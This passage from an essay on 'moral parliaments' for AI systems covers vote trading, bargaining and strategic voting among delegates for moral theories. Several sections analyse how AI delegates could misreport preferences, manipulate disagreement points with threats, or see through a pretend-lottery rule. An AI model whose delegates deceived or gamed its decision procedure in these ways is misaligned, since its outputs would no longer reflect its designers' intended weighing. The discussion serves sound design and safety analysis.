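Now suppose Theory 3 loses five points from the bridge and five from the compensation, instead of one from each. Theories 1 and 2 still gain 4 each by trading, so their incentive is unchanged, but Theory 3 now loses 10.

Theory 3's delegates can make deals too. Suppose that over a year each pair of theories has two proposals like these, six in all. Each proposal gives its sponsor +5, the sponsor's trading partner −1 and the remaining theory −5.

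| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theories 1 and 2 trade | +4 | +4 | −10 |
| Theories 1 and 3 trade | +4 | −10 | +4 |
| Theories 2 and 3 trade | −10 | +4 | +4 |
| All three trades | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| No trades | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each theory gains a total of 8 from the two trades it takes part in and loses 10 from the trade it is left out of. All six proposals pass, and every theory ends at −2. If the delegates had voted for what they preferred, all six would have failed and every theory would have stayed at 0. Trading therefore produces a dominated sequence here, whereas the city's three building projects led to one because the delegates couldn't trade.

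A theory can't protect itself by refusing to trade. If Theory 3's delegates stay out while the other two theories trade, Theory 3 ends at −10. Whatever else happens, two theories that trade with each other each end 4 higher than if they hadn't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting in its own interest whatever the others do, but all do worse when everyone does so. Delegates who foresaw the whole year would still make each trade, unless all three theories could agree to stop.

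Let s be the sponsor's gain, p the partner's loss and t the third theory's loss. Two theories gain from trading whenever s is greater than p, so they have no reason to consider t when they negotiate. But after all three trades, each theory's total is 2(s − p − t), which is positive only if s is greater than p + t. With t at 1, as in the first version of the estate's problem, every theory would end at +6. With t at 4, every theory would end at zero, and with t at 5, every theory ends at −2.

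Riker and Brams's own example goes in the opposite direction, with six proposals that all pass until trading defeats them. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, give the values that three voters place on each proposal:

| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
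| Voter 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Two of the three voters favour each proposal, so without trading all six pass and everyone gets 2. But Voter 2 would give up X, worth 2, to be rid of Y, which costs 4. Voter 3 would give up Y, worth 2, to be rid of X, which costs 4. They swap votes, and both proposals fail. Two similar trades follow:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 |
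| Voters 2 and 3 trade on X and Y | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Voters 1 and 2 then trade on W and Z | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Voters 1 and 3 then trade on T and V | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade leaves both traders better off by 2 and the other voter worse off by 6. After three trades, everyone has gained 4 and lost 6, and no proposal has passed.

Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for a society but that systematic trading can leave everybody worse off. An AI system that consults its parliament all day would be closer to the systematic case. Even occasional trades are safe only when outsiders have little at stake. In both examples, the outsider loses more from a single trade than the two traders gain together, if we treat the scores as sharing a unit.

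### Where the trading stops

Vote trading once had a better reputation among theorists. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that it lets voters express how strongly they feel, and Tullock claimed that it would end majority cycles. Critics worried that trading might go on forever, because every trade changes who holds the decisive votes and can set off another.

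If voters trade only in pairs and swap only votes that matter, trading must stop. Casella and Palfrey (2017) prove this in *Trading Votes for Votes* with a score. They weight each vote by how much its holder cares about that proposal, whether for or against, and add up the results. In Riker and Brams's example, each voter starts with a score of 18, so the total is 54. In every trade, both voters give up a vote worth 2 to them and get one worth 4, which raises the total by 4. Each of the eighteen votes can be worth at most 4 to its holder, so the total can't exceed 72. Trading stops after the third trade, at 66. The allocation is then stable because no pair of voters can gain from another trade, but everyone is worse off than at the start.

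Larger groups can avoid that result. In *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, Casella and Palfrey (2018) allow any group of voters to trade if every member gains. They prove that, for any number of voters and yes-or-no proposals, some series of trades always leads to a stable allocation, as long as preferences are separable. If every profitable trade has some chance of being the next one, the voters are certain to reach a stable allocation eventually. The outcome must also be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would be better for everyone, because the whole committee could trade to reach a better one if it existed.

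In Riker and Brams's example, the three voters could undo their trades and raise their payoffs from 0 back to 2. But Voters 2 and 3 would then have the same reason as before to trade on X and Y. Casella and Macé describe how the process can settle. After their first trade, Voters 2 and 3 trade with each other again, on W and V, so only Z and T pass. Voters 2 and 3 then get 5 each, and Voter 1 gets −8.

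This outcome is stable because neither Voter 2 nor Voter 3 can do better with Voter 1's help. It is also Pareto optimal, because any change that helped Voter 1 would hurt at least one of the others. So the theorem rules out an outcome in which everybody loses, but it allows two voters to make a deal at a third's expense. The example is symmetrical, so any two of the three could have done this. In a moral parliament, the theory that ends up at −8 might simply be the one whose delegates were last to find a partner.

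Delegates who look further ahead wouldn't necessarily do better. Casella and Macé report that when traders judge each trade by the final outcome of the whole chain of trades, there may be no stable allocation of votes that they can reach. They add that this result depends on a specific definition of farsightedness, and that other definitions need study. The result matters for AI because simulated delegates might look much further ahead than human legislators.

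Trading can also lead away from the Condorcet winner, the outcome that a majority prefers to each alternative. Casella and Macé explain that any such outcome must be the one the committee would reach without trading. This is a weak objection in a moral parliament, because majority preference ignores stakes, and the point of letting delegates trade was to take account of them.

Casella and Palfrey's 2017 paper also reports an experiment on pairwise trading, and they published a revised account of it in 2021. They put 85 students into committees of five, with two or three issues to decide. Each student started with one vote per issue and could see how many points each result was worth to everyone, and the points converted into money. For two or three minutes, with ten seconds added after each trade, students could offer to swap a vote on one issue for a vote on another. The software carried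 out the trades and then cast all the votes.

In 76 per cent of rounds with two issues, and 64 per cent of rounds in each of the two versions with three issues, trading ended with no pair able to gain from another trade. The theory predicted this stopping point well but was much worse at predicting individual trades. Only 17 to 26 per cent of trades immediately raised both traders' payoffs, compared with 1 to 3 per cent under random trading, and more than 40 per cent changed neither trader's payoff. Students often collected votes on the issues they cared about even when the extra votes made no difference, perhaps as insurance against later trades.

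In all three versions, the most common outcome was the one that would have occurred without trading, which also had the highest total payoff. In one of the versions with three issues, the theory predicted that trading would lead to a different outcome, with a low total payoff. The students seem to have avoided it partly because their trades were inexact. Inexact trades can leave one side of an issue with more votes than it needs, and then a single trade can't overturn the result. AI delegates that reliably found every profitable trade would leave fewer spare votes and so lose some of this protection.

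Trading votes for money has its own problems. In *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2010) studied a market in which people buy and sell votes on a single yes-or-no decision. They found an equilibrium that always makes one person a dictator, and in a large enough committee the result is worse overall than simple majority voting. Casella, Palfrey and Turban later found that vote trading improved on no trading when the leaders of the two opposing groups negotiated, while an anonymous market could be worse than no trading.

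The result for group leaders is more encouraging for a moral parliament, because delegates of the same theory share aims and could easily negotiate as a group. But these studies measure success by total gains in money. Adding up gains across moral theories would require the common scale that vote trading was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What holds a delegate to a promise?

In an early online attempt to formalise Bostrom's sketch, participants imagined a hundred delegates voting on ten bills in a known order. They noticed that the order complicates trading, because a delegate whose bill comes up late has to help first and trust the other side to help later. Delegates would therefore also bargain over which bill comes first.

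Suppose the estate's AI votes on the bridge today and on the compensation next month. Theory 2's delegates support the bridge, which lowers their theory's score by 1. Next month, Theory 1's delegates already have their bridge, and keeping their promise to support the compensation would lower their own theory's score by 1. If they break the promise, Theory 1 ends at +5 and Theory 2 at −1. Theory 2's delegates can foresee this and refuse to support the bridge, and then neither theory gets the 4 points it would have gained from the trade.

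In Casella and Palfrey's theory and experiment, nobody can cheat, because traders hand over their ballots on the spot. An AI system could do the same. When Theory 2's delegates vote for the bridge, the software would give them Theory 1's votes on the compensation to cast next month. This works well if the later question is already definite. It works less well if Theory 1 has sold its votes on "the next question about workers' rights". A proposal to replace half the workers with machines might or might not count, and whoever interprets the contract would have a good deal of power over the outcome. (The contract could also become unfair if the credences changed before next month.)

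Delegates may also keep their promises because they expect to trade again. Suppose each round of trading is worth 4 to Theory 1, and after every round there is the same chance, c, of another. Breaking a promise saves 1 now but loses the later rounds, which are worth 4c/(1 − c) on average. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if c is at least one in five. Casella and Macé describe a model by Carrubba and Volden that works the same way. Legislators support one another's bills as long as they care enough about the future, because anyone who defects can expect their own bills to fail.

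This requires delegates who remember what happened. If the AI starts every conversation without any memory of earlier ones, no delegate can build a reputation. Even with memory, cooperation may be incomplete. Casella and Macé also discuss experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy, in which people voted on a series of issues and could see how everyone had voted before. The participants returned favours to some extent, but issues early in the series passed more often than later ones. People who could set the agenda took advantage of this by putting their preferred issues first.

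Plant uses a similar argument to explain why a theory with 60 per cent credence wouldn't overpower one with 40 per cent. If the larger theory insists on eating meat tonight, the smaller theory will refuse to cooperate later, when the larger one wants something from it. This threat requires the smaller theory to have something to withhold, which it does in Plant's version because each theory owns a share of the person's future money and time. In a parliament where the most votes win, the threat works only if the delegates still believe in the pretend lottery.

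The parliament could also vote on the bridge and the compensation as a single package, so that both pass or neither does. Neither side then has to trust the other, and the AI doesn't need to remember past deals. But as Casella and Macé point out, whoever writes the package can add things to it. Suppose the estate's owner adds a clause that lowers every theory's score by 3 points. Theories 1 and 2 still gain 1 point each from the whole package, so it passes by two to one, even though all three would have rejected the clause in a separate vote.

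None of these methods protects a theory left out of the deal. When Theory 3 stands to lose 10, binding contracts, a good reputation and a package vote all make the other theories' deal more reliable. In the six-proposal case, every theory would have been better off if the delegates had been unable to trust one another, because nobody would have traded votes and all six proposals would have failed.

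### Would a bargain among all the theories protect outsiders?

Defenders of bargaining can reply that the harm comes from leaving a theory out of the talks. In Nash bargaining, every theory takes part, and none can end up with less than it would get if the talks failed. Suppose the AI adopts none of the six proposals if the talks fail, so each theory gets 0. Each proposal gives one theory 5 and takes 6 in total from the other two. If the AI adopts any of them, the three scores therefore add up to less than zero, so at least one theory would score below zero and refuse. The only deal all three can accept is to adopt none of the proposals, which avoids the loss of 2 each.

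A general bargain can also include good deals that two theories trading alone would miss. Suppose a seventh proposal, to restore an old chapel, is worth 12 to Theory 3 and −1 to each of the others. Together with the bridge and the compensation, it gives Theories 1 and 2 a total of 3 each and Theory 3 a total of 2. If Theories 1 and 2 had already traded votes with each other, they would have no reason to support the chapel.

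But then Theories 1 and 2 may prefer not to join the general talks, because they hold two thirds of the votes and can get 4 each without Theory 3. The Nash formula accounts for what happens if everyone agrees and what happens if the talks fail, but not for a separate deal between two of the three.

If theories may do this, the parliament may never settle. In the example with six proposals, suppose that Theories 1 and 2 have a deal that leaves Theory 3 at −10. Theory 3's delegates can offer to help pass the proposal that Theory 2 sponsors with Theory 3 as its partner, asking only that Theory 2 drop its deal with Theory 1. Theory 2 would go from 4 to 5, and Theory 3 from −10 to −1. This leaves Theory 1 at −5, so its delegates make the same kind of offer to Theory 3, which accepts and goes from −1 to 5. Theory 2 is now at −5, and its delegates turn to Theory 1. Each new deal is better for both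 theories that make it, and the offers can go round forever. Whichever combination of the six proposals is set to pass, some pair of theories can do better by making a different deal.

Miller shows that we should expect such loops. Miller assumes yes-or-no proposals, separable preferences and delegates who, without trades, vote on each proposal as they prefer. Under these assumptions, a majority coalition can gain by overturning the results of those votes only if majority preferences among the possible packages form a cycle. Logrolling by a majority is therefore a sign of the cycles that Tullock hoped it would eliminate. Trades that benefit only a minority don't always involve a cycle, but they can still harm everyone else.

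The participants in the online project raised a more worrying kind of coalition. Suppose an AI system helps design its successor, and somebody proposes that the new system represent only Theories 1 and 2. The delegates of both theories would vote for this because it would give them more influence over every later decision. Theory 3 would lose its seats in a single vote, and its delegates could never regain them by trading votes.

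An AI's designers can make the software refuse to carry out a vote trade unless every delegate has signed it. Designers of human legislatures can't enforce this rule, because members can always meet in private. Under the rule, Theories 1 and 2 can't make a trade without Theory 3's consent. The consent must cover the trades as well as the votes, because Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that a version of Riker and Brams's paradox persists even when the voting rule is unanimity.

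Requiring every theory's consent also gives theories with little credence a veto. Suppose a vaccination programme is worth +10 on theories that share 99 per cent of the AI's credence and −1 on a theory with the other 1 per cent, and none of the AI's other decisions matter on that 1 per cent theory. If failing to agree means doing nothing, the programme can't go ahead, because it is worse than doing nothing on the 1 per cent theory. Using credences as exponents in the Nash formula doesn't help, because the formula considers only options that every theory ranks at least as high as doing nothing.

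If the disagreement point is a lottery in proportion to credence, the small theory can only insist on its 1 per cent chance of stopping the programme, which seems much more reasonable. But the lottery protects outsiders less. Suppose that in the bridge and compensation case, the AI would follow one randomly chosen theory if the talks failed. Theories 1 and 2 would each carry out only their own favourite proposal, so Theory 3 would face a one in three chance of each. Its expected loss would be about 3.3, and it could no longer insist on losing nothing.

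Large bargains also take a lot of computation. Ten theories can form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. Even a central program that didn't go through all those groups would need every theory's rating of every proposal. A company could do this for a yearly plan, but probably not for every question from a user who expects an answer in seconds.

A less demanding method would let the delegates of two theories trade only after the AI had asked the other delegates how much their theories would lose. For the bridge and the compensation, the AI would ask Theory 3's delegates for a single estimate of their loss. The trade could go ahead if the loss was small by Theory 3's own standards; otherwise, the matter would go to a general bargain. This would give Theory 3's delegates a strong reason to exaggerate their loss.

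## Would delegates vote honestly once they learn how the rule works?

A delegate that has to say how badly a decision would hurt its theory has a reason to overstate the harm. Delegates can also gain by misstating how they rank the options.

An AI system is helping a hospital decide what to do with an empty building, which could become a clinic, a hospice or a car park. The system has 60 per cent credence in Theory 1 and 40 per cent in Theory 2. Each delegate ranks the three options, and an option gets 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and none for a last. (This is the Borda count, which William MacAskill has proposed for moral theories that rank options without scoring them.)

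| | Theory 1 (60 delegates) | Theory 2 (40 delegates), honest | Theory 2, misreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | clinic | hospice | hospice |
| Second | hospice | clinic | car park |
| Last | car park | car park | clinic |

If everyone votes honestly, the clinic beats the hospice by 160 points to 140. Theory 2's delegates prefer the hospice. If they pretend to think the clinic is worse than a car park, which nobody wants, the clinic drops to 120 points and the hospice wins with 140.

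When every theory does this, the unwanted option can win. Suppose the list also includes a laboratory, which a third theory favours. The three theories have credences of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, and the points run from 3 down to 0. Every theory considers the car park the worst option, but if all the delegates rank it second to hold back their rivals, it gets 200 points and no other option can get more than 180.

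A better way of counting votes would not solve the problem. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that under any voting rule that makes no use of chance, lets at least three options win and is not a dictatorship, some voter can do better by misreporting its preferences in at least one situation. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) starts from this theorem. The theorem still applies when voters have unequal weights, so a theory with forty identical delegates can be treated as one voter with more weight. Majority voting between two options avoids the problem, because a voter who lies about which one it prefers can only help the other.

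A lottery can also remove the incentive to vote dishonestly. Under random dictatorship, the AI draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. A delegate's ballot affects the outcome only if it is drawn, so the delegate should put its true favourite first.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) gives two reasons not to use this rule. First, it never picks a compromise. Suppose two theories each have a favourite option that is worth 100 to that theory and nothing to the other. The rule will pick one of those favourites even if a third option is worth 99 to both. Second, the rule is dangerous when an AI uses it repeatedly. In one of the paper's examples, a theory with 0.1 per cent credence wants to shut down the internet forever. It has a one in a thousand chance of winning a single draw, but a 63 per cent chance of winning at least one of a thousand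 separate draws. The AI could instead draw once, for a whole policy, before going into use. But different developers would still make their own draws, and each change in credences would seem to require another.

Newberry and Ord's delegates can compromise because they bargain before they vote, and bargaining gives them new reasons to lie. Imagine two equally credible theories that disagree about a stretch of coast. Theory 1 wants a port and Theory 2 a nature reserve, and each theory scores its own favourite at 100 and the other's at 0. If the talks fail, a coin toss decides, which is worth 50 to each. There are three compromises:

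| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large harbour, small reserve | 80 | 60 |
| Equal halves | 70 | 70 |
| Small harbour, large reserve | 60 | 80 |

Honest delegates would settle on equal halves, which is also the Nash solution. But Theory 2's delegates could claim that anything less than a large reserve is worth only 40 to them. The small harbour would then look like the only deal that both sides prefer to a coin toss, and Theory 2 would get 80 instead of 70. If Theory 1's delegates told the matching lie too, no deal would seem acceptable, and both theories would be left with the coin toss. The Nash formula ignores the scale of a theory's scores, but delegates can still lie about where a compromise falls between their theory's best and worst outcomes.

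### A lottery that never takes place

Newberry and Ord avoid these problems by assumption. They stipulate that the delegates expect a lottery, and they suggest in a footnote that the incentive to misrepresent preferences can be set aside in the same way. This is reasonable for imagined delegates. When Kira uses hers to work out a fair compromise about dinner, she can decide what they know and whether they lie.

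In the version of their theory without randomness, Kaczmarek and colleagues also have the moral theories bargain over a lottery that is never held. They answer the worry that this is ad hoc by saying that a theory of moral uncertainty is supposed to recommend a definite plan.

An AI can keep the stipulation if a single program calculates the outcome of the bargaining. The program stores each theory's scores, works out what delegates who expected a lottery would agree to, and carries out that agreement. There are no actual delegates to discover the trick, so the remaining worry is whether the scores are accurate.

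If the delegates are separate models that can see past results, they can discover the real rule quite quickly. When votes split 70 to 30, the larger side would win thirteen in a row less than 1 per cent of the time in a real lottery. After seeing thirteen such wins, a delegate that began 99 per cent sure of the lottery, and thought the only alternative was that the option with the most votes wins, should consider the alternative slightly more likely. Unanimous votes provide no evidence, because the same option would win under either rule, so delegates take longest to discover the rule in a parliament that nearly always agrees.

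Once the larger side knows that the most votes win, it has much less reason to compromise. If Theory 1 had 60 per cent credence in the dispute over the coast, its delegates would expect 60 from a lottery and Theory 2's would expect 40. The Nash solution would be the large harbour with a small reserve, worth 80 to Theory 1 and 60 to Theory 2. But if Theory 1's delegates know the rule, they can vote for the port and get 100, which leaves Theory 2 with nothing.

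Designers could erase the delegates' memories after each session, but then the delegates couldn't build the reputations that help enforce vote trades. Even without memory, a language model might recognise the trick in its first session, because Newberry and Ord's public explanation of it could be in the model's training data.

Delegates that learn by trial and reward can adapt to a voting rule without having any belief about it. Training strengthens whatever voting habits lead to good results, so if the option with the most votes wins during training, the delegates will learn habits that suit plurality voting. Developers could instead train them in a simulation with a real lottery, then switch to plurality and stop the training. The delegates would keep the habits they learned under the lottery, but they couldn't learn from anything that happened afterwards.

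### Threats and the disagreement point

A delegate can also get a better deal by making failure worse for the other side. Suppose an AI manages a charitable trust for two equally credible theories, which can divide 100 points in any proportion if they agree. Under the Nash solution, each theory gets the score it would have had if talks failed (d₁ for Theory 1, d₂ for Theory 2), plus half of what remains of the 100. Theory 1 therefore gets 50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2, so its delegates gain from any move that lowers d₂ by more than it lowers d₁.

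How delegates can shift the terms depends on the disagreement point. In each case below, the two theories would get 50 each if Theory 1's delegates did nothing to shift the terms. The numbers are invented, so the sizes of the gains mean little.

| Disagreement point | Scores if talks fail, before | Theory 1's move | Scores if talks fail, after | Theory 1's score under the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
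| Random dictator | 40 and 40 | lies about its favourite plan | 38 and 20 | 59 |
| Doing nothing | 0 and 0 | makes inaction costlier in an earlier vote | −5 and −25 | 60 |
| Each theory's worst option | 0 and 0 | proposes a plan that is terrible for Theory 2 | 0 and −40 | 70 |
| Property shares | 40 and 40 | threatens to spend its half against Theory 2's causes | 30 and 10 | 60 |

In the random-dictator case, each theory's favourite plan is worth 80 to itself and nothing to the other. Theory 1's delegates falsely claim that their favourite is a plan worth 76 to Theory 1 and −40 to Theory 2. If the talks failed, Theory 1 would lose only 2 points on average from this lie, while Theory 2 would lose 20. Random dictatorship gives delegates a reason to be honest when it decides the outcome, but not when it is only the fallback if bargaining fails.

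Doing nothing is harder to manipulate within a single session, because no delegate can change what inaction would lead to. But when an AI makes many decisions, a vote in one session can change what inaction would lead to in the next. Theory 1's delegates might vote to let the insurance lapse on a building that matters mostly to Theory 2's delegates, so that Theory 2's delegates urgently need a deal at the next session. It may also be unclear what counts as doing nothing for an AI that already runs a hospital's ventilators.

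The worst-case disagreement point is easy to manipulate if delegates can propose new options, as Newberry and Ord allow. A delegate can worsen a rival's fallback by proposing something bad enough for that rival, even if nobody would choose it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention a variant that considers only options on the Pareto frontier, which excludes an option if another is better on at least one theory and no worse on the others. This rules out proposals that only hurt a rival, but a plan worth 101 to Theory 1 and −40 to Theory 2 would still count, because nothing else scores as high on Theory 1.

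Property shares allow a more familiar threat, in which the owner of half the money promises to spend it against the other owner. Kaczmarek and colleagues define their disagreement point as what happens when each delegate spends its share as its theory recommends. A bluff therefore wouldn't change the disagreement point unless the delegate could also misrepresent what its theory recommends.

A defender of bargaining can say that moral theories don't make threats. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe the bargaining as only a metaphor and treat the disagreement point, the scores when talks fail, as something to choose so that the results are satisfactory. If a program calculates that point from accurate scores and a fixed list of options, the delegates can't bluff. But a theory may still gain from sincerely preferring an option that another theory considers harmful. Under random dictatorship,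 if Theory 1's true favourite is worth 80 to Theory 1 and −40 to Theory 2, the disagreement point is 40 for Theory 1 and 20 for Theory 2, and Theory 1 gets 60 from the bargain without anyone lying.

### What trained voters did

Ecoffet and Lehman tested some of these incentives in work first released in 2020, using reinforcement learning to train agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A trolley rolls towards a group of people, and the agent can reach a switch that diverts it towards one bystander. The size of the group, X, varies from 1 to 10. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, and the deontological one counts only harm that the agent causes.

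In the first method, Nash voting, each theory has its own neural network as a voter. The voters start each episode with equal budgets. At every step, they cast votes of any size for or against each available action, and these votes draw down their budgets. The program weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. Training rewards each voter only for its own theory's score.

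In the basic trolley problem, each voter had a reason to spend its whole budget on its preferred action whatever the stakes, so the theory with more credence always won. The utilitarian voter, for example, would spend as much to save one extra person as to save nine. When each episode had two dilemmas and the voters didn't know the stakes of the second in advance, they kept some of their budget for the second if little was at stake in the first. The number of people at risk then affected the result.

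Another version gave the agent a compromise:

| | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is the second-best option on both theories whenever X is more than 2, but Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor artefacts. Ecoffet and Lehman then trained the voters against opponents with randomly varied values, including those of a theory invented for the purpose. When these voters later faced the usual pairing of utilitarianism and deontology, they sometimes compromised. This gives some support to Newberry and Ord's idea that ignorance encourages compromise, although these voters were uncertain about their opponents, not the voting rule.

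Ecoffet and Lehman's second method, variance voting, prevents the voters from voting tactically. The program calculates the future value each theory expects from each action, scales these figures so that no theory gains from using larger numbers, and uses them as the votes. This method chose the compromise whenever the two credences were fairly close, and did so more readily as X rose.

Adding options can still change the result of variance voting. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a "doomsday" action, worth −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never chose it, but in many cases its presence changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Doomsday spread out the utilitarian scores so much that, after scaling, the difference between one victim and X victims was tiny. If X is 5 and the program scales the votes using only the options in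 a single decision, the two theories' votes are equally strong without doomsday, but adding it makes the deontological vote almost eight times as strong as the utilitarian one. A delegate that can propose options could exploit this without misreporting its preferences.

Honest votes can also go wrong if they rest on bad forecasts. In one version, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. Under both theories, lying without then pushing him does no good. Ecoffet and Lehman tried a common training method in which each theory's forecast assumes that the theory will control the next step. The utilitarian side voted strongly for the lie because it expected to win the vote on pushing, but it often lost that vote, so the agent had lied for nothing. Forecasts based on how the whole parliament would vote removed nearly all of these cases.

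These results come from small experiments with one training run per variant. Nash voting often failed to settle during training, and in the unstable cases Ecoffet and Lehman showed the result they judged most representative. When an episode contained two of the dilemmas that offered a compromise, they could not tell whether the voting had a stable outcome. They also raised the possibility, which they didn't test, that a voter might learn to create situations where its rivals have a great deal at stake, making those rivals use up their budgets before later votes.

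### Language models as delegates

A proof can show whether a rule rewards misreporting, but whether a particular system's delegates would misreport depends on those delegates. Ecoffet and Lehman's voters learned to vote tactically because training rewarded them for winning. An AI parliament built today might instead use language models instructed to speak for different moral theories, and these could behave quite differently.

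Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a benchmark to measure strategic voting by language models. It contains 600 small elections under five voting rules, and the model can gain by misreporting its preferences in exactly half of them. The prompt includes the model's assigned ranking, the other four voters' ballots and the rule. A program checks every ballot the model could have cast to determine whether a dishonest ballot helped. The instructions vary: some are to vote sincerely, some are to seek the best possible result, some include a reminder that honest voting is important, and some cast the model as an expert in voting theory.

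The paper reports baselines but no results for actual language models. A program that fills in ballots at random finds a profitable lie in 22 per cent of the elections where one exists, and casts a dishonest ballot in 93 per cent of those where lying can't help. A confused model would also cast many dishonest ballots, so they are weak evidence of strategy. The benchmark makes manipulation easier by showing the model everyone else's ballots. Human voters rarely know these, but delegates inside one AI system might if they could read its logs.

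Other kinds of neural network can learn to manipulate votes. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe work by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 networks on eight voting methods with different amounts of information. The networks learned to manipulate the Borda count fairly easily but had more trouble with instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. An AI's designers could choose a rule that is hard to exploit, but a more capable delegate that can see the ballots may still manipulate a rule that small networks with limited information could not.

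Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested language-model agents in matching markets, which assign people to places such as schools using the rankings that participants submit. The agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people did in comparable experiments. But the agents' honesty didn't closely follow their incentives. They were not always more truthful under top trading cycles, a method in which lying gains participants nothing, than under another method that can reward lies.

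This is somewhat encouraging for an AI parliament, because it suggests that language models don't automatically exploit every opportunity to lie. But it means that designers can't rely on a strategy-proof rule to produce honest delegates. The agents were also ranking possible matches, which is very different from defending a moral theory against rivals over hundreds of sessions. Hoshino and colleagues also found that formal matching methods generally led to more stable and efficient outcomes than free negotiation between the agents, which is a reason for caution about letting delegates talk until they reach a deal.

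Delegates may also fail their theories by giving in too easily. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes debates between pairs of language models about 1,000 everyday dilemmas posted online. Depending on the pair, the models agreed at once in 53 to 66 per cent of cases. In another 25 to 39 per cent, they agreed within four rounds after at least one of them changed its verdict. These models were giving their own judgements rather than representing a theory, so changing their minds may have been sensible. In a moral parliament, a delegate that changed sides so readily would leave its theory without a representative, even though the AI's credence in the theory had stayed the same.

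Instructing delegates to be faithful to their theories could create another problem, because moral theories disagree about lying. As Ecoffet and Lehman note, a utilitarian might lie to save a life when a deontologist would insist on telling the truth. A faithful utilitarian delegate would misreport its ranking whenever it expected the lie to do more good than harm, but a delegate for a theory that forbids lying would always vote honestly. The parliament would then give more influence to theories that permit deception. In the hospital's vote, the clinic would beat Theory 2's hospice unless Theory 2 permitted the lie about the car park.

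## What happens to old bargains when credences change?

The AI that manages the country estate has built the deer bridge. Theory 2's delegates voted for it last month because Theory 1's delegates promised to support the workers' compensation this month. When they made the deal, each of the three theories had a third of the AI's credence. Several things could happen before the second vote.

The AI might encounter new moral evidence, such as a convincing philosophical argument against Theory 2, that lowers its credence in the theory from 33 to 5 per cent. Theory 2 would then lose most of its seats. The compensation would still be worth +5 according to Theory 2, but the AI would have to decide whether to keep a promise to a theory it considers almost certainly false.

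It might instead find court records showing that the estate paid the workers years ago. This new empirical evidence doesn't change how many seats Theory 2 has, but its delegates have now given up a point on the bridge for the promise of a second payment, which is worth nothing on their theory.

Or the company that supplies the AI might update the underlying language model, and the new version, given the same arguments, might assign Theory 2 a credence of 5 per cent. The credence would then have drifted without anyone finding a flaw in the theory.

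| | Seats | What the deal is worth to each theory | Reason to drop the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New moral evidence | change | stays the same | the AI no longer believes the theory it owes |
| New empirical evidence | usually stay the same | changes | the delegates made the deal on mistaken assumptions |
| Drift | change | stays the same | none |

The two kinds of evidence can overlap. Evolutionary debunking arguments, for example, rest partly on biology but can change credences in moral theories. Drift is harder to separate from moral evidence in practice, because in both cases the AI finds that its credence in Theory 2 is 5 per cent. It can tell them apart only if it has a record of why the credence changed.

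Drift also differs from evidence in being predictable. An agent that handles evidence properly can't expect future evidence to lower a credence on average, because an agent who expected that should lower the credence now. Drift doesn't follow this rule, so if each of the last four updates took five points from Theory 2, its delegates can reasonably expect the next one to do the same, and they will want to use their votes while they still have them.

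### A deal about the size of the universe

Even when the seats stay the same, an old deal can leave an agent in a strange position. Wei Dai described a case in his 2014 post *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* "Astronomical waste", a phrase Bostrom used in the title of a 2003 paper, is the loss of all the good lives that unused resources in space could have supported.

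Dai imagined two people, Tom and Eve. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares much more about her near future than about later years. They don't know how much computation, and hence how much life, the universe can support. They think there is a 50% chance that the limit is about 10^120 operations and a 50% chance that it is at least 3^^^3, which is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high.

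They agree that if the universe turns out to be small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, which is $1 million. If it turns out to be large, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Tom expects to lose $450,000, but the deal is good by his standards as long as a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the large universe as in the small one. Eve can't use the extra room, so she cares only about the money, and she expects to gain $450,000.

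Delegates in a moral parliament could make the same trade with votes. Those who care about astronomical waste would give up their votes in small universes for more votes in large ones. Dai wrote that by 2014 the best guess in cosmology was that the universe is small in this sense. If Dai had had a parliament when a large universe seemed likely enough, delegates who care little about astronomical waste would now control it. Total utilitarianism would have almost no influence, even if Dai's credence in it had not fallen.

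Dai had no such parliament and made no such deal. In a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai described the argument as being about a deal that a total utilitarian should have agreed to, which might make it rational to act as if the deal existed. Dai also granted that a total utilitarian may not accept this. The argument fits updateless decision theory, on which an agent keeps to the policy that would have looked best before it saw its evidence. The discussion under the original post acknowledged that this theory could be wrong. An AI that ran a parliament would face a less hypothetical problem, because its delegates might have made the deal and the software might have recorded it.

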